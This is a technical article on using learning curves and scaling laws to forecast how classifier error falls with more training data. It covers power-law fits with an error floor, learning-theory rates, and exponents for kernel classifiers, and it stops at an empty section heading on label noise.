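# Forecasting the returns to more training data from scaling laws for classifier error

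## Learning curves and what an exponent says about returns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. It learns from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. Its builders then count its mistakes on a test set, a separate collection not used in training. Larger training sets usually lead to fewer mistakes, and for many classifiers the decline is regular enough to extrapolate. Someone who has trained a classifier on ten thousand examples can estimate its error with a million before paying to collect and label them. Such estimates rely on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the size of its training set, the size of the model or its computing budget.

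Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, measures how good a classifier is with the data in hand. Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2018) point out in *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* that it does not show whether more labelling would be worth the cost. Estimating that requires the learning curve, the plot of error on new data against n, the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over all the training sets of size n that could have been drawn, because the result from a single sample can be far from typical. They distinguish it from the training curve, which plots error against the number of training steps and which many neural-network researchers also call a learning curve. A training curve that has flattened means that more steps on the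 same data will not help much, but it does not forecast the effect of new data.

### Two measures of being wrong

Misclassification error is the share of test examples that get the wrong label. It is easy to understand but rather coarse, since a near miss and a confident mistake count the same. Cross-entropy loss accounts for confidence by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each example's correct label. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Most networks train on the loss because it responds smoothly to small changes in the model, but the people who use the classifier mostly care about the error.

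Language models can also be treated as classifiers. Given a stretch of text, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The text is the input, the token that actually follows is the label, and the classes are the whole vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes the task as "classification over the entire vocabulary". Unlike in photograph classification, many contexts have several good continuations, so *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats the label of a context as a probability distribution over tokens. Even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which continuation the writer picked, so its loss stays above zero.

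### The power law and its floor

The standard formula for a learning curve is

error(n) = E + A n^(−b)

where "error" can stand for either measure. E is the irreducible error, the part that remains with unlimited data. The rest, A n^(−b), is the excess error, and it is all that more data can remove. A sets its overall size, and the data exponent b sets how fast it shrinks.

Cortes, Jackel and Chiang estimated E for an industrial problem in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*. They tried to predict trouble on AT&T's long-distance lines from 16,325 histories of transmission faults. A third of the histories ended in trouble, so always guessing "no trouble" gave an error of 33%. Their best network reached 29%. To find out how much lower the error could go, they trained networks of increasing size and estimated the error each would approach with unlimited data. The estimates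 levelled out at 24%, and a quite different type of classifier gave 25%. They concluded that the records imposed a minimum error of about 25%, whatever the classifier and however many records it was trained on. Their best network had therefore already achieved about half of the possible reduction from 33%.

The classifier can also create a floor. If a model is too simple for its task, its error levels off above the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible predictor. A larger model would then lower E, but more data would not.

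Subtracting E from the error and taking logarithms gives log(error − E) = log A − b log n, a straight line with slope −b. Without the subtraction, the log-log plot is curved. Its slope at any point is −b times the fraction of the error above E, so when E makes up half of a classifier's error, the exponent appears to be half its true value.

Suppose that the error floor E is 5%, the exponent b is 0.5, and the classifier makes 15% errors with 1,000 examples. With 10,000 it makes 8.2%. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes, without subtracting E, gives an exponent of 0.26 and predicts 4.4% error at 100,000 examples. That is below the floor, and the true figure is 6%. Leaving out E makes the estimated exponent too small and the forecast too optimistic.

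Leaving out the floor is a common mistake, and its effect in practice is about as large as the arithmetic suggests. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results from six models in the Pythia family of open language models and found that dropping the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and the squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. The algebra is the same for data. However, drawing the straight line requires an accurate value of E, especially far along the curve where little excess remains, and people usually don't know E until they have fitted the curve.

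### Three regions of a real curve

The power law describes only the middle of a real learning curve. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) divides the curve into a small-data region, where the model does no better than guessing; a power-law region; and an irreducible region, where the error levels off at its floor.

Hestness and colleagues could see the first of these on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from which they drew training sets of 1 to 800 images per class. Below roughly 25 images per class, the networks sat near 99.9% error and a loss of 6.9 nats, the same as blind guessing. Someone whose pilot runs had stopped at 20 images per class would have seen a flat line and might have concluded that data were useless for the task, just before they began to help. Hestness and colleagues also found that badly tuned networks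 could stay at guessing level even with enough data for the power law, so a flat start does not always mean there is too little data.

The far end of the learning curve is harder to observe. None of their real applications reached the irreducible region, and they confirmed it only on toy problems. The error floor in a forecast is therefore often estimated from the fit, with no runs close enough to test it. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, sensibly conclude that an exponent describes a particular family of models over the measured interval.

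### From exponent to returns

In the power-law region, using k times as much data multiplies the excess error by k^(−b), whatever the starting point. Halving the excess error therefore takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, a factor called the data multiplier.

| Data exponent b | Data multiplier | Excess error removed by doubling the data | Excess error removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
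| 1 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.3 | about 10 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.07 | about 20,000 | 5% | 15% |

The bottom of the table matters most, since neural networks tend to have exponents well below 0.5. Small errors in measuring the exponent also distort forecasts most there. If a forecaster takes b to be 0.1 when it is really 0.07, halving the excess will require about twenty times as much data as forecast.

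The percentages apply to excess error, not total error. The AT&T network had an error rate of 29%, four points above its floor. If its exponent had been 0.5, ten times the data would have removed 68% of those four points and brought the error rate to about 26.3%. No exponent could have lowered it by more than four points. Each tenfold increase in data also removes fewer points than the last. With b at 0.3, an excess of eight points falls to about four with ten times the data, two with a hundred times and one with a thousand.

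The same formula can be used to calculate how much data a target error rate requires. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) did this for several applications, using targets that experts considered desirable. Reducing image classification error from 19.4% to 5%, with an exponent of 0.309, would require 81 times the data. Reducing the error of a model that predicts the next word from 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word, with an exponent of 0.066, would require 100 times the data. The image error would fall by about three quarters, while the word error would fall by only about a quarter with a somewhat larger increase in data. The hundredfold estimate is probably too low, because their formula had no E and they had chosen a target near an estimate of the entropy of English, the unpredictability that remains for a perfect model. If that entropy estimate was right, the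 target was close to the floor, and the curve would have flattened well before a hundredfold increase in data reached it.

The exponent also depends on how error is measured. In the ImageNet runs of 2017, misclassification error fell with an exponent of 0.309. Top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct label is missing from the model's five best guesses, fell with an exponent of 0.488. At those rates, training on ten times as many images cuts misclassification error by about half and top-5 error by about two thirds, even though the networks and photographs are the same. Cross-entropy loss had an exponent of 0.35, but Hestness and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the other two because the loss has a different range.

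In theory, the gap between loss and error can be much wider. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that for smooth losses, which include cross-entropy, the general bound on excess error shrinks only as the square root of the excess loss when that loss is near zero. The square root halves the exponent, so if the excess loss falls with b = 0.3, the bound on excess error falls with an exponent of 0.15. Halving the bound then takes about 100 times the data, compared with about 10 times to halve the excess loss. Actual error can fall faster than the bound, but a good forecast of loss is not enough by itself to determine how quickly error will fall.

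### The first projections

These curves have been used for forecasting since the early 1990s, when computing time was short. *Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, describes a new network for reading handwritten digits that would take three weeks to train on the full set of 60,000. The researchers wanted to know beforehand whether it was worth the wait. Comparing candidates on a small sample was risky because learning curves can cross, so a classifier that does better than another at 10,000 examples may do worse at 50,000.

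Their method doesn't require knowing the floor E in advance. As n grows, test error falls towards E, while training error (the error on the training examples themselves) rises towards it because a larger set is harder to memorise. They assumed that the two approach E symmetrically, along the same power law. The sum of the two errors is then the constant 2E, and the difference is 2A n^(−b), which doesn't contain E and is therefore a straight line on log-log axes. They measured both errors at moderate sizes, read E, A and b off the two lines, and extended the curve to the full database. The method requires a training set too large for the network to memorise, since otherwise the training error is zero.

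After training a new network on 12,000 digits, researchers could see that it would beat the old one, but not by how much. They fitted a curve to three data points, which predicted that training on 60,000 digits would bring the new network's error below half that of the old one. They then trained it on 60,000 digits, which took three weeks, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. This is only one successful forecast, over a fivefold increase in training data, and forecasters now often extrapolate much further.

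Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, fitted power laws to the error of decision trees, which classify an input through a branching series of tests. They used the curves to project the error at a given training set size n, the data needed for an acceptable error, and the cost-effectiveness of collecting more. Later comparisons have mostly supported the power law. Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021), in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, found that a power law with a constant term fitted and predicted better than logarithmic or exponential curves on 130 datasets and four types of classifier. However, Viering and Loog conclude from the wider literature that no single formula suits every learner.

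### The order of work

A forecaster now follows much the same steps as the Bell Laboratories group did, with some steps added at the start and end. The forecaster chooses the error measure first, because E, A and b all depend on it, and then uses theory or similar tasks to estimate what b should be, so that an unusual result can be recognized. Next, the forecaster runs the pilot, a series of small training runs at several sizes, all past the guessing region, and fits the curve with its floor included.

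The fit needs to be checked before anyone relies on it. Zhao and Ren recommend leaving some pilot sizes out of the fit and predicting them, repeating runs with different random seeds, and looking for a trend in the differences between predicted and measured values, which would mean that the slope or the floor is changing. If the curve passes these checks, the forecaster extends it to the size of interest, with a margin of error that widens the further the curve is extended. The result is a predicted error or loss on data like the training data. Interpreting it as a capability has to come last because that requires evidence about how the error relates to what the system can do, which the learning curve does not provide.

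## Rates that learning theory guarantees

Some limits on b follow from mathematics alone. The usual setting has two labels and examples drawn independently from one distribution. The learner starts with a class H of candidate rules, each of which assigns a label to every possible input, and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Learning theory limits how much worse the chosen rule can do on new data than the best rule in H.

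### Counting the rules

Suppose that H is finite and one of its rules is perfect. The learner will find a rule with no training mistakes, but a bad rule may also have passed by luck. A rule whose true error exceeds ε labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), and there are at most |H| bad rules. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |H| e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

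ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the training set perfectly has an error of at most ε. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. Its exponent here is 1, meaning that ε falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

If no rule is perfect, a single mistake no longer eliminates a candidate. The learner has to compare error rates measured on a sample, which fluctuate like the share of heads in n coin tosses, by an amount of order 1/√n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, one rule's training error misses its true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Summing over the rules as before gives

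ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

as a limit on the gap between training error and true error for every rule in H at once. The exponent has dropped to 1/2.

A rule with 1,000 yes-or-no settings belongs to a class of 2^1000 rules, so ln|H| is about 693. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the first formula limits the error to 0.7%, while the second limits the gap to 5.9%. The excess error could be twice the gap, since training error may be too low for the chosen rule and too high for the best one. Ten times the data would reduce the 0.7% to 0.07%, but the 5.9% only to 1.9%. Extra confidence barely loosens either limit, because δ enters through a logarithm. Lowering δ to one in a million leaves the first figure at 0.7%.

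*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues) derives a bound that joins the two cases. If x is the first formula's value and E is the error of the best rule in the class, the excess error is at most 2√(Ex) + x. While x is large compared with E, the bound falls roughly as 1/n. Once x drops below 4E, the square-root term is the larger one and the bound falls more like 1/√n. For the class of 2^1000 rules with E at 1%, this change comes at about 17,400 examples. If the real curve bends likewise, a pilot that stops before the bend will give an exponent that is too large and a forecast that is too optimistic.

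### Infinite classes

Most classifiers have continuously adjustable parameters, so |H| is infinite and the formulas above give no useful bound. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, takes the place of ln|H|. It is the size, V, of the largest set of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes if x is at least t", V is 1, because a single point can get either label but no such rule can label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no". A class of VC dimension V can label n inputs in at most about n^V ways, compared with 2^n for an unrestricted class. The union argument therefore works with labellings in place of rules.

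*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives the resulting limits as C(V + ln(1/δ))/n when a perfect rule exists and C√((V + ln(1/δ))/n) when none does, where C is a constant. The exponents are still 1 and 1/2. The paper also gives three reasons why these bounds are of little use for neural networks. First, the VC dimension of a modern network is usually far larger than its training set, so the bound on its error exceeds 100%. Second, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, whereas the measured error of large networks tends to fall or stay level as they grow. Third, the bound falls at the same rate on every dataset, while measured exponents vary between datasets and are often much smaller.

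### Noise near the boundary

Rates between 1/√n and 1/n depend on how noisy the labels are near the boundary between the classes. Let p(x) be the probability that input x has the label "yes". The best possible rule predicts "yes" wherever p(x) is above 1/2. Where p(x) is very close to 1/2, a learner needs many examples to determine whether p(x) is above or below 1/2.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, studied problems in which p(x) stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, measured by the margin h, the smallest value of |2p(x) − 1|. Labels are noiseless when h = 1 and can be completely random when h = 0. If the class contains the best possible rule, the worst-case excess error is of order √(V/n) up to n = V/h² and V/(nh) after that, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method can beat these rates on all such problems.

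Returns can therefore be fast even when the irreducible error is high. If every label has a 25% chance of being wrong, whatever the input, E is 25% but h is 1/2, and the excess error can still shrink about as fast as 1/n. A small margin h delays this faster rate. With V = 1,000 and h = 0.1, it begins only at 100,000 examples. The slope of this bound therefore gets steeper with more data, while the slope of the bound of Haussler and colleagues gets shallower.

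Alexandre Tsybakov had earlier allowed p(x) to come arbitrarily close to 1/2, provided that few inputs lie there. His exponent is b = θ/(2θ + r − 1), where θ is 1 for a clean margin and grows as more inputs lie near the boundary, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the class is. With r = 0.5, the exponent is 0.67 at θ = 1 and 0.57 at θ = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as θ grows. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, then disproved a conjecture that 1/n was the fastest achievable rate under low noise, by showing that classifiers that estimate p(x) and threshold it at 1/2 can converge faster than 1/n if p(x) is regular enough.

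### When error falls faster than loss

Misclassification error can fall exponentially with more training data when a clear gap separates the classes. Viering and Loog trace the first proof to Thomas Cover and Peter Hart's work on the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. If two equally common classes are far enough apart, this classifier makes a mistake only when all n training examples came from the other class, so its error is 2^(−n). When the classes overlap, the error can level off above the best possible value. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and p(x) = x, the classifier's error approaches 1/3, with the gap above 1/3 shrinking roughly as 1/n², while the best possible error is 1/4.

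The training loss need not fall at the same speed as the error. *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2017) analyses kernel classifiers, which are linear in a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. The paper's classifiers learn a score by minimising squared loss on labels of +1 and −1, then predict the score's sign. The excess squared loss typically falls no faster than 1/n, but the excess error falls exponentially if the labels have a margin and the kernel can represent a score with the right sign everywhere.

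If labels are +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and 10% of them are wrong at random, the ideal score for a "yes" input is 0.8. A classifier that gives it 0.5 has an excess squared loss of 0.09 on that input, but its prediction is already the best possible. Once every score is close enough to its target to have the right sign, the excess error is zero, while the loss continues to fall as the scores improve. The expected excess error is therefore no larger than the probability that the scores are not close enough, which falls exponentially with the number of training examples, n. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2018) extended this result from squared loss to a wide class of differentiable convex losses.

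Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues suggest that distinguishing very different objects, such as cars and pedestrians, satisfies the margin condition. That is plausible for clear photographs, but the condition has to hold for every input, so one kind of truly ambiguous image would break it. Depending on the margin, error can fall more slowly or much faster than loss, so a forecaster who needs an exponent for error should measure it directly.

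### Average cases

Around 1990, several groups began to calculate typical learning curves in place of worst-case ones, with methods from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of matter from averages over its many possible states. They averaged over training sets and over the rules that remain consistent with the data. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found four forms for large n:

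| Labels | Classifier | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Deterministic, with one correct parameter setting | A/n |
| Noiseless | Deterministic, with a whole region of correct settings | A/n² |
| Noisy | Deterministic | A/√n |
| Noisy | Stochastic | E + A/n |

The exponent is 2 because the share of surviving settings that are wrong and the average error of those wrong settings both fall as 1/n. The calculation relies on the "annealed approximation", which replaces the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average. Viering and Loog report a check on a linear rule in two dimensions, for which the exact answer is known. The true curve is 2/(3n) and the approximation gives 1/n, so the approximation has the right exponent but overstates the error by 50%.

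The results for cross-entropy loss are simpler. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proves that the average loss of a noiseless two-class machine with d adjustable parameters, trained on n examples, approaches d/n whatever its architecture. *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* (Amari and Murata, 1993) allows noisy labels. If the true rule is in the model and training maximises the likelihood of the data, test loss approaches E + d/(2n) and training loss approaches E − d/(2n). The two curves are symmetric about the floor, E, as the Bell Laboratories group had assumed. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, test loss would be 0.005 nats above the floor. These formulas apply to regular models with many more examples than parameters, which excludes many modern networks.

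Average learning curves do not always fall smoothly. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found power laws for networks with continuous weights and smooth responses, but some other networks jumped from poor to perfect generalisation. One such network is a linear classifier whose N weights can each be only +1 or −1. Haussler and colleagues proved that, for large N, any rule of this kind that fits 1.448N or more examples is almost certainly perfect. For 10,000 weights that is about 14,500 examples, whereas the VC bound, which grows as N^1.5, would require about a million. The jump also depends on the class containing a nearly perfect rule. In one variant, it disappeared from Haussler and colleagues' bound once the best error in the class exceeded about 1.2%. Seung and colleagues also warn that their approximations generally give the wrong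 shape when no rule in the class is perfect.

Haussler and colleagues also derived four bounds for the same classifier with noisy inputs, each using a different amount of information about the problem. The exponents were 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 2, ignoring logarithmic factors in the last two. All four bounds are correct upper limits on the same curve, though their data multipliers range from 4 down to 1.4. The exponent of a bound therefore depends on the information used in the proof as well as on the problem.

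### The worst case is not one curve

A uniform bound has to hold for every distribution at every sample size n, and the worst distribution can change as n grows. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a bound therefore traces the upper envelope of many learning curves, and that this envelope can have a different shape from every one of them.

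For example, the error on every problem in a series can fall exponentially while the envelope, the highest error across the problems at each training set size n, falls only as 1/n. Suppose that in problem k the classifier makes mistakes on only one kind of input, which makes up a fraction 1/k of the data, and that it learns this kind from a single example. Its average error after n examples is then about e^(−n/k)/k. With 100 examples, the highest error is 0.37%, on problem 100. With 1,000 examples, the highest is 0.037%, on problem 1,000, and the error on problem 100 has dropped below one in a million.

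Bousquet and colleagues note that to observe the uniform rate in an experiment, researchers would have to measure learning curves for many distributions and keep only the worst error at each n. A forecaster who collects more data from one source sees a single curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) is therefore misleading when it moves directly from a uniform bound to "the learning curve is a power law" with exponent 1/2.

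The learning curve can depend on which rule in the class is true, even when the class and the distribution of inputs are fixed. Haussler and colleagues considered rules that answer "yes" when every feature in some chosen subset is present, with each of N features present half the time. If the true rule always answers "yes", each example rules out about half of the features that could still be in the subset, so about log₂N examples are enough, or roughly ten for 1,000 features. If the true rule always answers "no", their bound on the error has no sudden drop and declines slowly, roughly as a power law.

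### Rates for one distribution at a time

Bousquet and colleagues therefore asked for a weaker guarantee. A class has a "universal" rate R if some learning method keeps the expected error below C·R(cn) on every distribution for which the class contains rules with error zero or arbitrarily close to it. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They proved that, except for trivially small classes, the best rate is always exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

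Finite classes have exponential rates, by the same union argument as before. Let ε now be the smallest error above zero among the rules in H, which is a fixed property of the problem. The chance that any imperfect rule fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. With 2^1000 rules and ε = 1%, this bound is negligible at 100,000 examples. With ε = 0.1%, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until n is close to 700,000. Both curves eventually fall exponentially, but a forecaster who doesn't know ε cannot tell when the fast decline will begin.

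Thresholds show where the 1/n rate comes from. If t can be any real number, some wrong thresholds are always arbitrarily close to the right one, and the gap between the nearest examples on either side shrinks only as 1/n. If inputs and thresholds are whole numbers, the learner only needs to see the inputs next to the boundary, so the rate is exponential. The class of all possible rules (all measurable functions) is at the other extreme. Some methods eventually learn any of these rules, but for every method and every slowly falling curve, there is a distribution on which the error repeatedly exceeds that curve.

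Two structures separate the cases. A class has an infinite Littlestone tree if someone can keep choosing inputs forever so that, whatever labels the earlier inputs received, either label for the next one still fits some rule in the class. Threshold rules on the real line have such a tree, because the interval that could contain the threshold always has a midpoint to choose next. An infinite VCL (VC-Littlestone) tree is a stronger version in which the rounds use one input, then two, then three, and so on, and every combination of labels within a round must remain possible.

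*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi, 2022) proved that the same three rates hold for any fixed number of labels, which would include a language model's vocabulary. But the theorem requires that a perfect rule exist, and none exists for next-token prediction. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) removed that requirement for problems with two labels and found four possible rates for the excess error.

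| Class of rules | Best rate if a perfect rule exists | Best rate with no such restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, without an infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

The notation e^(−o(n)) means that methods can come arbitrarily close to an exponential rate without reaching it on every distribution. An excess error of o(n^(−1/2)) eventually becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of 1/√n, but the improvement can be as small as a logarithmic factor that grows slowly, so the theory guarantees no exponent above 1/2 for that kind of class.

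The rate also depends on the learning method. The best rates often require specially designed methods. Bousquet and colleagues give classes that can be learned at exponential rates, but on which a learner that only minimises training error can be arbitrarily slow. Hanneke and Xu (2025) showed in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that without a perfect rule, such learners have only three possible rates: e^(−n), o(n^(−1/2)) and arbitrarily slow.

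### Using the rates in a forecast

A forecaster can use 1 and 1/2 as reference values for b, the exponent of misclassification error. If a pilot gives b close to 1, the labels are probably clean or have a good margin, but whether the slope will flatten as the error approaches its floor is worth checking. If b is well below 1/2, as it usually is for large neural networks, the class may be so rich that theory guarantees no rate, the training method may not find the best rule, or the pilot may be too small to show the eventual rate. Only the last explanation gives a reason to expect faster returns later, and a pilot alone cannot confirm it.

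The uniform bounds can also give a safe sample size for small classes of rules. With 2^1000 rules and 95% confidence, about 70,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 1% if a perfect rule exists. If none exists, about 3.5 million examples guarantee that training error and true error differ by at most 1 percentage point. Far fewer may be enough in practice, so these figures are poor estimates of what a project will need.

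None of these results gives the value of b for a particular task. The uniform rates do not depend on the data distribution, and the universal rates depend on it only through constants that are not known in advance. Calculating an exponent requires more specific assumptions about the inputs, the target and the model.

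## Deriving the exponent for kernel classifiers

For kernel classifiers, the exponent of misclassification error can be calculated from two measurable properties of a task. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. It defines a fixed set of features, and the classifier predicts a label from the sign of their weighted sum. *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives the exponent for two standard ways of choosing the weights and compares it with learning curves on real images. The result is also relevant to neural networks, because a very wide network whose features barely change during training behaves like a kernel classifier.

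The two properties come from older work on kernel regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. In 2007 Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito derived worst-case rates for its squared error from two numbers, the capacity α and the source r. Later studies found the same rates for typical data, and learning curves on several real datasets came close to them. For classification, however, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues point out in the journal version of their work, *Error scaling laws for kernel classification under source and capacity conditions* (2023), that the known worst-case bounds fall too slowly to match the error even for idealised Gaussian data, so classification needs its own calculation.

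### Capacity and source

Let ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on be the kernel's features, uncorrelated and in order of decreasing variance. A target function f*(x), equal to the sum of θ_k ψ_k(x) over all k, determines the labels: +1 where f* is positive and −1 where it is negative. There is no label noise, so the irreducible error is zero and all of the error is excess error. Cui and colleagues assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that

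variance of ψ_k = k^(−α) and θ_k = k^(−(1 + α(2r − 1))/2)

with α above 1 and r at least 0.

The capacity α describes how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one feature to the next. With α = 2, the tenth feature has a hundredth of the variance of the first, so inputs differ mainly along a few directions. With α close to 1, the variance is spread over many more directions and the task is harder.

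The source r describes how well the target lines up with the high-variance features. Feature k contributes θ_k² k^(−α) = k^(−1−2αr) to the variance of f*, so the variance beyond the first k features falls roughly as k^(−2αr). Cui and colleagues measured α = 1.51 and r = 0.07 for one set of photographs. If the power laws held exactly, about a third of the target's variance would lie beyond the first hundred features. For a set of handwritten digits, with α = 1.65 and r = 0.39, about 0.1% would.

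When r > 1/2, the squares of the θ_k have a finite sum, and a kernel classifier with finite weights can reproduce f* exactly. When r < 1/2, the sum is infinite and the classifier can only approximate f*.

The capacity can depend on both the kernel and the data, but sometimes the data alone determine it. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose variances fall as a power law. For kernels that raise the dot product of two inputs to a fixed power, the feature variances fall with the same exponent as the input variances if that exponent is above 1. If the exponent is below 1, the amount of data needed for kernel regression depends on the inputs' effective dimension, which is their total variance divided by the largest single variance. Inputs with 10,000 coordinates and an exponent of 0.5 have an effective dimension of about 200.

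### Error as an angle

The learned weights and the target weights each define a direction in feature space, with a flat boundary at right angles to it. The classifier is wrong on exactly the inputs that fall between the two boundaries. When the features are Gaussian, the probability of an error is the angle between the two directions divided by 180 degrees. At 90 degrees the error is 50%, no better than guessing, and at 18 degrees it is 10%. Each feature counts toward the angle in proportion to its variance, so a wrong weight on a low-variance feature adds little error.

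The calculation tracks the misalignment, which is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle. For small angles the misalignment is roughly the angle squared, so the error is proportional to the square root of the misalignment. If the misalignment falls to a hundredth, the error falls to a tenth.

### The two rates

A maximum-margin classifier, also called a hard-margin support vector machine, separates the two classes of training examples with the widest possible gap. Cui and colleagues substituted the power laws for the features and the target into known equations for the angle and worked out how each term changes with n. The result amounts to a balance between two sources of error.

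Suppose the classifier has learned the k strongest features and ignores the rest. The ignored features leave a misalignment of about k^(−2αr), and so an error of about k^(−αr). Estimating k weights from n examples adds an error of about k/n, which has the same form as the V/n rate for classes that contain a perfect rule. Learning more features reduces the error from ignored features but increases the estimation error. The two errors are equal when k^(1+αr) = n, and the error is then about n^(−αr/(1+αr)).

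Ridge classification instead minimises the squared difference between the weighted sum and the label, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty, a form of regularisation, keeps the classifier from relying on weak features. Because the labels are either −1 or +1 while the weighted sum varies continuously, even the best weights leave an average squared difference of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. Cui and colleagues suggest that this misfit acts like a lot of noise. It raises the estimation error from k/n to √(k/n), and the balance then gives n^(−αr/(1+2αr)).

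The full formulas limit how much a large r can help:

maximum margin: b = α min(r, 1/2) / (1 + α min(r, 1/2))

ridge with the best λ: b = α min(r, 1) / (1 + 2α min(r, 1))

The maximum-margin exponent therefore stops increasing once the kernel can represent the target exactly, while the ridge exponent increases until r = 1. The maximum-margin exponent is still always larger. When r is at most 1/2, the two formulas have the same numerator, but ridge has the larger denominator. When r is above 1/2, the ridge exponent is at most α/(1 + 2α), which is less than the maximum-margin exponent of α/(2 + α) whenever α is above 1. As α grows, the maximum-margin exponent can approach 1, but the ridge exponent cannot exceed 1/2.

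For tasks with r up to 1/2, halving the error requires multiplying the training data by 2^(1 + 1/(αr)) for maximum margin and by 2^(2 + 1/(αr)) for ridge, so the multiplier for ridge is exactly twice as large. Both multipliers depend only on the product αr.

In simulations with 10,000 Gaussian features, averaged over 40 training sets, the error closely followed the predicted slopes. The classical worst-case exponent did not fit. For α = 2 and r above 1/2, the classical exponent is 0.4, while the new formula gives 0.5.

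The balance also helps explain why the curve is a power law. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) treats each feature as a separate small task and follows the loss over training time. The total error over many tasks follows a power law if their sizes and difficulties are distributed as power laws, even if the error on each task does not. The power law holds over a wider range when there are more tasks. A model with room for only the strongest M features never learns the rest, so its error has a floor that more training cannot lower.

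### What wrong regularisation costs

A ridge classifier reaches its best rate only if λ shrinks at the right speed as the training set grows. If λ = n^(−ℓ), the classifier learns the features whose variance exceeds λ. With a small ℓ, it ignores too many useful features. With a large ℓ, it fits the labels of individual training examples through weak features. The exponent is

b = ½ min(2ℓ min(r, 1), (α − ℓ)/α)

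for ℓ up to α, and zero beyond that. For a task with α = 2 and r = 1/2, it gives the following values:

| Speed ℓ at which λ shrinks | Data exponent b | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (λ fixed) | 0 | None: the error levels off |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 64 |
| 2/3 (best) | 1/3 | 8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 2 or more | 0 | None: the error levels off |

The row for a fixed λ shows what happens when someone tunes λ on a small pilot and keeps that value for larger runs. The error flattens, and they may mistake the plateau for irreducible error, though retuning λ at each size would remove it. Maximum-margin classifiers avoid the problem, at least without label noise. Cui and colleagues found that, for r up to 1/2, a vanishing penalty gives a rate at least as fast as any other, but their argument uses two assumptions that they checked only numerically.

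Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, analysed kernel regression during training when the feature variances fall as a power law. The model learns strong features first, and it learns all features faster with more data. When the weight updates are noisy, test error falls to a minimum and then rises as the noise builds up. Their theory relates the best stopping time to the penalty and to the exponent of the feature variances. If all runs stop at the same step, the learning curve may therefore mix the effect of more data with the effect of a badly chosen stopping time.

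### What label noise changes

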